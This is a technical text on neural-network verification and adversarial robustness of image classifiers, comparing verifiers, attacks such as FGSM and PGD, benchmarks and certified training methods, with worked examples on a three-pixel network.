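Charon, the verifier from *Optimization and Abstraction*, first uses a gradient-based attack to search the region for a misclassified image. If the search finds none, Charon attempts a proof with intervals or zonotopes. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each half. A rule determines whether the proof uses intervals or zonotopes and where Charon cuts the region. Charon's developers tuned this rule automatically on 12 problems about aircraft collision avoidance, so the tuning used none of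 the image classifiers in the test.

The test had 602 brightening problems on seven networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. Charon solved 59.7% more problems than AI2 with 64 zonotopes, and 84.7% more than AI2 with one. However, a problem counted as solved if it was either proved safe or shown to be unsafe, and AI2 can only prove safety.

Charon found 123 counterexamples on the 585 problems that involve fully connected networks, which limits how many more regions it could have proved safe than AI2 with 64 zonotopes. If Charon had solved all 602 problems, it would have proved at most 602 − 123 = 479 regions safe, and AI2 would have solved about 377. Charon's lead in proofs alone is therefore at most 27%, and it is smaller if Charon solved fewer than 602 problems.

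The counterexamples show that at least 21% of the 585 regions are unsafe, so a verifier that only produces proofs could not have solved more than 79% of them. On the same problems, Reluplex found one counterexample and ReluVal, which splits regions and bounds each part with a refined form of intervals, found none. Both are complete, but a gradient-based attack can often find an error in a small fraction of the time they need. Counting both proofs and counterexamples, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, including every one that ReluVal solved, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

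A counterexample from Charon may be an image that the network still classifies correctly, but by a small margin. To guarantee that it stops, Charon is allowed to return any image whose margin is at or below a small positive tolerance. In the three-pixel network, the brightening region for δ = 0.2 is safe, but its worst image, (0.6, 1, 0.9), has a margin of only 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, Charon could return that image as a counterexample. A sensible tolerance would be far smaller, and a user can check any returned image by running the network on it.

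The comparison with AI2 has two weaknesses. First, it does not measure the original program, which Charon's developers could not access. They reimplemented AI2 from its published description, using the same zonotope library as Charon, which makes the comparison of methods fairer. Second, the result mostly concerns fully connected networks. Only 17 of the 602 problems use the one convolutional network, and the reimplemented AI2 with 64 zonotopes timed out on all 17.

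### ImageStar against DeepPoly and DeepZ

An ImageStar is a centre image plus weighted sums of other images, with linear constraints on the weights. A zonotope allows only a separate range for each weight, so there are shapes an ImageStar can describe exactly that a zonotope can enclose only in a larger shape. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* compares ImageStars with DeepPoly on three MNIST networks and 100 correctly classified pictures. The regions tested turn bright pixels nearly black, so these results do not concern brightening in AI2's sense. The table gives the percentage of pictures proved safe at the setting that changes the fewest pixels over the narrowest ranges, and at the one that changes the most pixels over the widest ranges.

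| Network | DeepPoly, mildest | ImageStar, mildest | DeepPoly, hardest | ImageStar, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86 | 87 | 65 | 71 |
| Medium | 86 | 99 | 38 | 88 |
| Large | 90 | 99 | out of memory | 99 |

ImageStar proved at least as much as DeepPoly in every setting, and its advantage was much larger on the medium network than on the small one. It was slower than DeepPoly on the small network, by a factor of about two at the hardest setting, but faster on the medium and large ones. The paper reports that it was 16.65 times faster on average on the large network, counting only the five of nine settings in which DeepPoly did not run out of memory.

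The ImageStar team ran its own versions of both competitors, written inside its tool NNV, which seems to have affected the results. The zonotope version proved no region safe on any of the three networks. For one picture of a 0, it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for DeepPoly and 0.74 for ImageStar. AI2, using zonotopes, proved 80% of brightening regions safe on a convolutional MNIST network at some of the larger budgets. Differences in the networks and regions may account for part of the contrast, but a score of zero on boxes at most four grey levels wide is surprising enough to raise doubts about the implementation.

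The paper's appendix contains a better-controlled comparison. It uses AI2's actual brightening region and ERAN, the software in which DeepZ's developers released their method. The network is a CIFAR-10 classifier that got only 48 of 100 pictures right, and the test covers those 48. The second column below is the grey levels divided by 255, as with AI2's budgets earlier.

| δ | Grey levels that can rise | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by ImageStar | Time for DeepZ (s) | Time for ImageStar (s) |
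|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 254 | 48 | 48 | 115 | 78 |
| 0.008 | 253 and 254 | 46 | 47 | 122 | 155 |
| 0.010 | 253 and 254 | 46 | 47 | 123 | 154 |
| 0.012 | 252 to 254 | 44 | 46 | 130 | 454 |
| 0.015 | 252 to 254 | 44 | 46 | 129 | 468 |

The five budgets produce only three different regions for each picture, because 0.008 and 0.010 give the same region, as do 0.012 and 0.015. Within each pair, the counts are identical and the times nearly so. These repeated regions would make a plot of the results against δ level off twice, which a reader could mistake for the network's robustness levelling off.

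No pixel rises by more than three grey levels in this test, compared with 21 at AI2's largest budget. ImageStar proved one or two more pictures safe than DeepZ at four of the five budgets, but took about three and a half times as long as DeepZ at the two largest. Someone with a large test set might run DeepZ on everything and use ImageStar only on the few pictures DeepZ leaves undecided.

### Why these percentages do not make a ranking

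DeepZ proved 92% of the CIFAR-10 pictures safe at δ = 0.015, and AI2's zonotopes proved 80% of the MNIST pictures safe at δ = 0.045. The two results come from different networks, different pictures and very different amounts of brightening, so the higher percentage does not show that DeepZ is the stronger verifier.

| Comparison | Region | Pictures or problems | What counts as success | Competing programs |
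|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | brightening, δ up to 0.085 | 10 pictures per dataset | a proof | original Reluplex |
| Charon | brightening | 602 problems | a proof or a counterexample | rewritten AI2, original Reluplex and ReluVal |
| ImageStar, MNIST | bright pixels made nearly black | 100 pictures, all classified correctly | a proof | rewritten DeepZ and DeepPoly |
| ImageStar, CIFAR-10 | brightening, δ up to 0.015 | 48 pictures, all classified correctly | a proof | original DeepZ |

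The proportion of regions a verifier proves can depend heavily on the network. With the same pictures and budgets, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 regions (95%) on the six-layer MNIST network and 45 of 60 (75%) on the nine-layer one. A difference of 20 percentage points between two papers could therefore come entirely from their use of different networks.

Success rates also depend on the denominator. ImageStar's 46 successes at δ = 0.015 are 96% of the correctly classified pictures but 46% of the 100 pictures originally selected. AI2's successes can include pictures that the network misclassified from the start. The time limits are also hard to compare, because an hour on one machine is not equivalent to 1,000 seconds of processor time on another.

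Some comparisons within a single row of the table are reliable. Zonotopes proved far more properties than intervals did on AI2's MNIST networks, and Charon's search found many errors that Reluplex and ReluVal missed within the time limit. Ranking methods across rows would require running the original programs on the same networks and regions.

### Searching for the largest certified bound

The comparisons so far are counts of successes at a fixed budget. To compare defences, Gehr and colleagues instead measured how far along the FGSM segment they could certify each network. They found this bound by bisection. Starting with a range of budgets, they tested the midpoint, kept the upper half if the verifier succeeded and the lower half if it failed, then repeated the test on the remaining half.

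The three-pixel network illustrates this for the picture (0.6, 0.85, 0.9). On the FGSM segment up to δ, the DeepZ-style zonotope gives a lowest margin of 0.115 − 0.6·δ when δ exceeds 0.05. Six tests, starting from the range 0 to 1, give the following results.

| Test | Budget tried | Lowest margin | Result | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.185 | no proof | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.035 | no proof | 0 to 0.25 |
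| 3 | 0.125 | 0.040 | proof | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | proof | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21875 | −0.016 | no proof | 0.1875 to 0.219 |
| 6 | 0.203125 | −0.007 | no proof | 0.1875 to 0.203 |

The search returns 0.1875, the largest budget at which it obtained a proof. The zonotope can certify the segment up to about 0.192, but six tests can only locate the answer to within 1/64, or about 0.016. Checking all 64 budgets on that grid would give the same answer with more than ten times as many tests.

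Bisection assumes that if a verifier fails at one budget, it would also fail at every larger one. Safety itself has this property: if a segment is unsafe, every longer segment is also unsafe because it contains the shorter one. But an approximate verifier can occasionally fail on one region and succeed on a slightly larger one, because its approximation happens to work better there. Bisection may then miss the largest provable budget, but the bound it reports is still valid because the verifier has proved that exact segment safe.

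### Four networks on the FGSM segment

Gehr and colleagues retrained the MNIST convolutional network with each of three defences. The first adds a term to the training loss that penalises errors on FGSM images. The second, the ensemble defence, is similar but also uses attack images made from other networks. The third trains the network on images from an iterated version of FGSM. Gehr and colleagues computed each network's FGSM direction for 20 random pictures and ran bisection to depth 6 with zonotopes.

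| Network | Average certified bound | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.026 | 7 |
| Trained on FGSM | 0.031 | 8 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 | 11 |
| Trained on iterated attacks | 0.209 | 53 |

They conclude that training on iterated attacks greatly increases provable robustness to FGSM, and that the other two defences help only slightly. The data support the first conclusion well. The network trained on iterated attacks had the largest bound on all 20 pictures. If it and, say, the ensemble network were equally likely to have the larger bound on each picture, the chance of it winning on all 20 would be about one in a million.

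The small differences are less reliable. If bisection started from the range 0 to 1, every individual bound is a multiple of 1/64. An average of 0.026 over 20 pictures is then 33 steps in total, and an average of 0.031 is 40. The whole benefit of training on FGSM is therefore seven steps over 20 pictures, which another 20 pictures could plausibly erase. The ensemble's lead over FGSM training is 14 steps, which is more convincing but still less than one step per picture.

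Even a perfect measurement would compare only these four networks. Gehr and colleagues trained one network per defence, for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) with FGSM, 12 epochs with the ensemble, and 10,000 steps with iterated attacks. Retraining for longer or from a different random start might change the order of the two weaker defences, but would be much less likely to close a fivefold gap.

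#### Robust or just easy to prove?

A certified bound can rise because the network has become more robust or because the verifier's approximation of it has become tighter. Using the same verifier for all four networks does not rule out the second cause, because the approximation may be much looser on one network than on another.

A small rewrite of the three-pixel network makes this visible. Score A is x2 + x3 for every valid picture. The same number can be computed as

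x2 + 0.8 + ReLU(x3 − 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − x3)

The rewritten network gives every valid image the same scores as the original, so it is no easier to attack. But when the FGSM segment extends beyond 0.1, the third pixel crosses 0.8, and each new unit is on for some images and off for others. The zonotope encloses each unit separately and does not capture that only one can be on at a time, so the largest budget it can certify drops from about 0.192 to about 0.142.

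The 2026 verification competition includes problems built on this effect. Ladner and colleagues describe the tool Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to leave more of its units undecided within the region without changing the network's behaviour. Its developers use it to make old test problems harder.

Training a network to resist attacks can also make it easier to analyse. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, the networks trained this way had fewer linear pieces, and a zonotope loses less precision when fewer units switch along the segment. This may explain part of the eightfold increase from 0.026 to 0.209.

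A simple addition to the experiment would have shown how much of the gap between the two networks comes from the verifier. It is easy to run the network at many steps along a single line and record the first error, which gives an upper limit to compare with each certified bound. If the undefended network typically fails at 0.03, its average certified bound of 0.026 is almost exact and the comparison measures robustness. If it typically fails at 0.15, most of the gap comes from the verifier.

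#### One direction for each network

The bound also applies to only one direction, which differs between networks. A defence could score well by making its network's FGSM direction ineffective for attacks, without protecting the rest of the L∞ ball.

In such a case, comparing two classifiers on the segment can rank them in the wrong order. A linear classifier with the margin x3 − 0.75 has a margin of 0.15 on the example picture, and both its FGSM segment and its L∞ ball are safe up to a budget of 0.15. The three-pixel network is safe up to 0.192 on the segment but only up to 0.105 on the ball. AI2's measure would rank the three-pixel network higher, even though an attacker who can change any pixel needs a smaller budget to fool it.

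An average can hide differences between pictures as well. If a network has a bound of 0 on ten pictures and 0.4 on the other ten, its average is 0.2, the same as a network with a bound of 0.2 on all 20. At a budget of 0.1, the first network is certified on half the pictures and the second on all of them. Gehr and colleagues guard against this by also plotting the spread of the bounds, including the minimum and maximum for each network.

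### What the verification competition tests now

The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, removes many obstacles to comparing results from separate papers. Every tool gets the same networks and regions in common file formats, and runs under the same time limits on machines of equal cost. According to Kaulen and colleagues, eight teams took part in 2025 and had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test problems. NNV, the tool in which ImageStar first appeared, came fifth of thirteen tools in 2026.

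The image problems in the 2026 edition specify a range of changes:

| Problem set | What may change |
|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | every pixel, by up to 1/255 |
| Traffic signs | every pixel, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | from a single randomly chosen pixel value to all 150,528 |
| MetaRoom, indoor scenes | each pixel, within the range it covers during a tiny camera movement |
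| Distribution shift, MNIST | the slant of the digit, as imitated by a second network |

The 2025 edition already included the transformer and traffic-sign problems. None of the five sets in the table uses AI2's brightening region or an FGSM segment. MetaRoom is closest to brightening in form because it gives each pixel its own lower and upper limits, but those limits come from camera movement. In some of the VGG16 problems, as in brightening, only certain pixels can change, but they are chosen at random rather than by brightness. Relusplitter has a link to lighting because some of the networks it rewrites come from an older set named Cifar Biasfield, and a "bias field" in imaging is a smooth variation in brightness across a picture.

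The competition's file format can express both regions, so it is not the reason they are absent. A brightening region is a list of lower and upper limits, one pair per pixel, which the old version of the format can express directly. In an FGSM segment the pixels change together, so the old version needs an extra layer in front of the network that takes the step size as its only input. The new version, which the organisers introduced in 2026, allows linear relations between inputs and should be able to describe the segment directly.

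A more likely reason is that the organisers want problems that separate the best tools. The developer of SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, argues that a problem set is of little further use for measuring progress if his tool can solve almost all of it. A segment with one degree of freedom, or a brightening region in which a few dozen pixels change slightly, might well be that easy for the small networks that AI2 and Charon used, though nobody seems to have tested this by entering such problems.

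The pressure for difficult problems also makes the competition's success rates a poor measure of a network's robustness. For the vision transformers, the team behind α,β-CROWN removed every picture for which an attack succeeded or a simple CROWN-like method quickly found a proof, then randomly chose 100 of the remaining pictures for each network. Suppose that, out of 100 unfiltered pictures, an attack fools the network on 40 and the simple method proves 30 safe. Only the other 30 can enter the competition. A tool that proves 15 of those has a success rate of 50%, but the network is robust on between 45 and 60 of the original 100 pictures. Rates on filtered problems also can't be compared with the rates from AI2's unfiltered test.

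The scores measure robustness even less directly because they are relative. On each problem set, the tool with the most points receives 100, and the others receive scores in proportion to their points. If the best tool solves 30 of 100 problems and another solves 15, both without errors, they score 100 and 50. This ranks verifiers fairly and gives every problem set the same weight, but a tool can score 100 without solving every problem.

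The competition also includes a later version of AI2's comparison of defences. The developers of the verifier CORA contributed a set of problems on networks that share an architecture but were trained either ordinarily or with one of two methods designed to make proofs easier. Each problem has a limit of about 30 seconds, so the set tests whether such training makes quick verification possible. For the six certification-trained networks mentioned earlier, Ladner and colleagues give the share of 10,000 test pictures proved safe within an L∞ ball of a fixed size. Their sample is 500 times as large as the one in AI2's comparison, which gave an average bound along one direction instead.

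## Checking certified results against stronger attacks

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from a picture to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Carlini and Wagner (2016) warn in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a weak attack can leave the upper bound too high to be useful.

For the three-pixel network and the picture (0.6, 0.85, 0.9), intervals certify L∞ budgets up to about 0.023, and FGSM first finds an error at about 0.192. These two results don't show that a budget of 0.08 is safe or that one of 0.15 is not. A verifier that certifies larger budgets or an attack that finds errors at smaller ones would narrow this gap. The attack in the last two rows is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one long one.

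| Verifier | Attack | The nearest error lies between |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | FGSM | 0.023 and 0.192 |
| Intervals | PGD with ε = 0.12 | 0.023 and 0.12 |
| Zonotope | PGD with ε = 0.12 | 0.105 and 0.12 |

The certified radius and the attack size have to be in the same norm to be compared. In the L2 norm, the nearest image of class B is about 0.147 away, so a certified L2 radius of 0.14 would be correct. It would seem to contradict a successful L∞ attack of size 0.12, even though that result would also be correct.

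### Three accuracies for a test set

For a whole test set, researchers usually fix the budget and count pictures. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, report three percentages for each network:

- clean accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly before any change
- accuracy under attack, the share that it classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no error within the budget
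- certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the whole region safe

For a given network and perturbation budget, accuracy on the original images is at least as high as accuracy under attack, which is at least as high as certified accuracy. The region of allowed perturbations includes the original image, so an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation cannot count as robust. If an image has a valid certificate, no attack can find a counterexample within that region. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy.

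RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists a clean accuracy of 44.73% for a 2020 CIFAR-10 network trained for verification. At ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy under attack is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so it is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

If published figures break the order, something is wrong. The attack may have left the ball, the two tests may have used different pictures or pixel scales, or the verifier may be unsound. Comparing results picture by picture is stricter than comparing totals, because one picture with both a certificate and a counterexample reveals a mistake even when the totals look plausible.

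### Why surviving FGSM is weak evidence

FGSM misses every error in the example at budgets between 0.105 and 0.192. It tries only one perturbation per image at a given budget, so a network that withstands it may still fail on others. Carlini and Wagner point out that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

A defence can perform well against weak attacks and still provide almost no protection against stronger ones. Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second of the same design to reproduce the first network's probabilities. It reduced the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, one for each of three ways of measuring the perturbation, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. The upper limit on robustness obtained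 from the earlier attacks was therefore far too high.

### Projected gradient descent

With a budget ε and a step size α smaller than ε, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random image in the L∞ ball around the original picture x, with all pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, returns to the nearest permitted value.
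5. Stop if the network misclassifies the image. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.

In the example with ε = 0.12, the second pixel may range from 0.73 to 0.97 and the third from 0.78 to 1. Suppose the random start is (0.65, 0.90, 0.86) and α = 0.04. The second pixel is already brighter than the third, so h3 is on and the attack direction is (0, 1, −1).

| Stage | Image | Margin for A |
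|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.65, 0.90, 0.86) | 0.066 |
| After one step | (0.65, 0.94, 0.82) | 0.022 |
| Second step, before projection | (0.65, 0.98, 0.78) | −0.022 |
| Second step, after projection | (0.65, 0.97, 0.78) | −0.017 |

The projection lowers the second pixel from 0.98 to 0.97, and the image is still misclassified. FGSM with the same budget left a margin of 0.043. PGD also finds the error when it starts from the clean image, but it takes five steps because the first two only darken the third pixel until h3 turns on.

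Some random starts fail. If the second pixel starts below 0.78, the third pixel can never become darker than it, so h3 stays off and the gradient never moves the second pixel. The search then ends with a margin of 0.078. About 21% of random starts fail this way, so testers run PGD several times. Three independent starts would all fail less than 1% of the time. Testers don't know the share of bad starts on a real network, so they can't say how many runs are enough.

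### Gradient masking

PGD fails more badly when the gradient itself is useless. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are misleading or vanishing, but the network still misclassifies the same inputs. Masking can be a deliberate defence or an unintended result of training.

Multiplying both scores of the three-pixel network by 2,000 causes it. Every prediction stays the same, but the margin at the clean picture rises from 0.09 to 180. The probability of class B is then about 10^−78, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0. The computed gradient of the loss is also 0, so FGSM returns the original picture. PGD stays at the random start in the table, where the margin is now 132. The image (0.65, 0.97, 0.78) is still misclassified, and an attack that follows the gradient of the margin instead of the loss finds it in the same two steps as before. Carlini and Wagner also found that the choice of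 objective can greatly change an attack's success.

Masking can inflate accuracy under attack but not certified accuracy. If a network has high accuracy under attack but hardly any certificates, masking is therefore a possible explanation. The network may also be robust but hard to verify.

One test for gradient masking needs no verifier. At ε = 0.5, every L∞ ball contains the same uniform grey image, so, as with contrast changes at γ = 1, only pictures of one class can be robust, roughly a tenth of MNIST or CIFAR-10. If accuracy under an attack is much higher than this, the attack is missing errors that must exist. It is also a warning sign if FGSM fools a network more often than PGD does. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates such checks. One of them flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but 12 cases are too few to justify relying on that check alone.

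### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training creates attack images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This is slow with PGD because each step of the attack needs another gradient calculation. FGSM needs only one, but training on its images can end in catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how, within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD falls to 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would therefore miss the failure.

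With the extra unit from the discussion of FGSM segments, which adds 2·ReLU(0.65 − x3) to the score of A, the network withstands FGSM at ε = 0.3 but not at some smaller steps. Training only on full steps of 0.3 rewards such a unit, because the loss never includes errors at smaller steps. PGD with a step of 0.1 finds one of the network's errors after two steps from the clean picture, at (0.6, 0.95, 0.7).

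In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed in *Fast is better than free* that a random start before the FGSM step can prevent the collapse. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from the paper at 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. A larger network from the 2018 paper that popularised PGD training has 87.14% and 44.04%. One-step training thus came within a percentage point of multi-step training in accuracy under attack, while a collapsed network would have scored about zero.

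Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early symptom. Shortly before the collapse, a few "abnormal adversarial examples" appear, for which the attack lowers the loss it was meant to raise. The three-pixel network has one if the extra unit's weight is 4 instead of 2, because its FGSM image at ε = 0.3 then has a margin of 0.135, higher than the clean picture's 0.09. The paper also reports that penalizing such examples during training prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation.

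Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern triggers a learned response. Here the FGSM perturbation is the trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual change in the network's weights. These explanations may well describe the same event at different levels, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

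The remedies for the collapse are better developed than the theory. Besides random starts and penalties, *SORA* lists methods that adapt the size of the attack step during training. De Palma (2025) found in *On Using Certified Training Towards Empirical Robustness* that a training method meant for certification can also prevent the collapse if tuned for that purpose.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

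With PGD, the tester must choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. AutoAttack removes these choices by running a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and needs only the network's scores, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

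RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, which lets the attack shift each colour value by up to eight levels out of 255. The top entry correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% under attack, so even the best defended network fails on more than a quarter of the attacked images. Its developers trained this very large network with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list correctly classifies 94.78% of clean images and none under attack.

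A fixed set of attacks can also miss errors, as three other entries show.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy known | What found the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with gradients adapted to the defence |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | attack images made on a related network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | more restarts, mainly of Square Attack |

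MeanSparse would rank first if RobustBench used AutoAttack alone, but it ranks by the lowest known accuracy. The paper that introduced RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit stronger results. The benchmark's maintainers say that adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence, take a long time and cannot be standardised. The 73.71% is therefore still an upper limit, which a new attack could lower.

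### Training networks for certification

Proofs would settle the matter, but networks trained with PGD are very hard to certify. Mao and colleagues put their certified accuracy at about 0%, because the verifier did not certify the network on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be as high as about a quarter. Even so, certificates for these networks are clearly rare and take a lot of computation.

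Certified training makes proofs easier by including the verifier's bounds in the loss. The basic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes the whole ball through the network as intervals, then computes the loss from the lowest margin the intervals allow. For the example at ε = 0.12, the possible training losses are as follows.

| Loss computed from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.090 | 0.649 |
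| FGSM image | 0.043 | 0.672 |
| PGD image, the worst in the ball | −0.017 | 0.702 |
| Intervals | −0.455 | 0.946 |

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the attack image, which is at most the true worst loss in the ball, whereas IBP minimises the interval loss, which is at least that worst loss. Once training has made the interval margin positive, the interval calculation proves that the network classifies every image in the ball correctly. IBP training reduces accuracy on clean pictures because the network has to keep its intervals narrow at every layer, which rules out some functions that would classify those pictures better.

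Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks than training with looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The successors of IBP therefore keep the intervals but use them less strictly. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the image that PGD finds. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.

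Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss with a teacher, a network already trained with PGD. The new network is trained to match, on attacked images, the teacher's probabilities for the clean versions. The losses of all these successors can underestimate the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

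The table lists the highest certified accuracies in two comparisons from 2026, one by Melis and colleagues and the other by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, carefully tuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
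| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks only | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε is enough to certify the prediction.

On MNIST, AD-CERT reaches 93.98%, which is two fewer pictures in every 10,000 than the original IBP method certifies with better settings. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that methods of this type have reached their limit on MNIST, and find that progress at large budgets has stalled. At 8/255, IBP already reached 35.28% in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, so its successors have added only about half a percentage point on ReLU networks.

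A network with slightly less than the highest certified accuracy can be the better choice if its clean accuracy is higher. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues obtained a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about one point lower than AD-CERT's, but its clean accuracy is almost three points higher. They recommend comparing methods across the whole range of such trade-offs instead of using one network per method.

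Kaulen and colleagues also warn that published figures are too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test pictures. When they chose settings on separate pictures, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse for every method. They tuned on the test set for their own MNIST figure too, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean very little.

### How much accuracy a certificate costs

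Melis and colleagues tested each AD-CERT network alongside its PGD-trained teacher, which has the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
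| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Each zero is again based on ten pictures. For the AD-CERT networks, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by 0.7 to 3.3 points, so their true robust accuracy is known quite precisely. Gaining this certainty barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reduces clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5.

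RobustBench's 73.71% and SortNet's 40.39% belong to different networks, so together they do not give lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of either one. The true robust accuracy of RobustBench's top network could be close to 73.71% or well below it.

### Attack first, then certify

An efficient test begins with attacks, as Charon and SuperSimple do. The tester fixes the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and the set of pictures, then sets aside the pictures that the network misclassifies unmodified. PGD with several restarts and then AutoAttack search the balls around the remaining pictures for errors. The verifier processes only the pictures for which neither attack finds an error. Any counterexamples it finds count as successful attacks, and the pictures on which it runs out of time are undecided.

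Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures and the network classifies 950 correctly. The attacks fool it on 200 of these, which leaves 750 for the verifier. The verifier proves 600 safe, finds counterexamples for 30 and times out on 120. The report should give a clean accuracy of 95%, an accuracy under attack of 72%, a certified accuracy of 60% and an undecided share of 12%. It should also state the attacks used and the time limit.

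Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can rank two networks differently. Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with two methods, AD-CERT and CC-DIST, under the same conditions. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%), but AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%). Either network could be more robust, because about 10% of the pictures were undecided for CC-DIST and about 3% for AD-CERT.

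Comparing training methods does not require a long time limit. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and still found the same set of best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

Certifying only the images that survive the attacks leaves out those that could expose a mistake by the verifier. The tester should therefore also run the verifier on a few dozen balls in which an attack has already found an error, much as SoundnessBench tests verifiers on planted counterexamples.

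## Judging what a certified radius says about security in practice

A result of "60% certified at radius 0.5" can be a strong guarantee or a nearly worthless one, depending on the norm, the pixel scale, the images tested, and whether the certificates are proofs or statistical estimates.

The pixel scale is the easiest of these to overlook. Many classifiers begin by subtracting an average from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. If the divisor is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 measured after this step is 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, an L∞ radius of 0.5 is half a grey level.

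The certified share also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights and the same method gives a different network each time. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies between runs much more than ordinary accuracy does, and by more than most published improvements. A network that did better than average on one test set did not always do so on a second. Small gains, such as the half percentage point that newer methods have added to IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, therefore need several training runs before they count as progress.

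### Converting between norms

If none of the n values in an image changes by more than a, the L2 size of the change is at most a·√n. An L2 ball of radius r therefore contains the L∞ ball of radius r/√n, so a certificate for the L2 ball also covers the L∞ ball. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009.

| Dataset | Values per picture | L∞ radius guaranteed by an L2 radius of 0.5 | In grey levels |
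|---|---|---|---|
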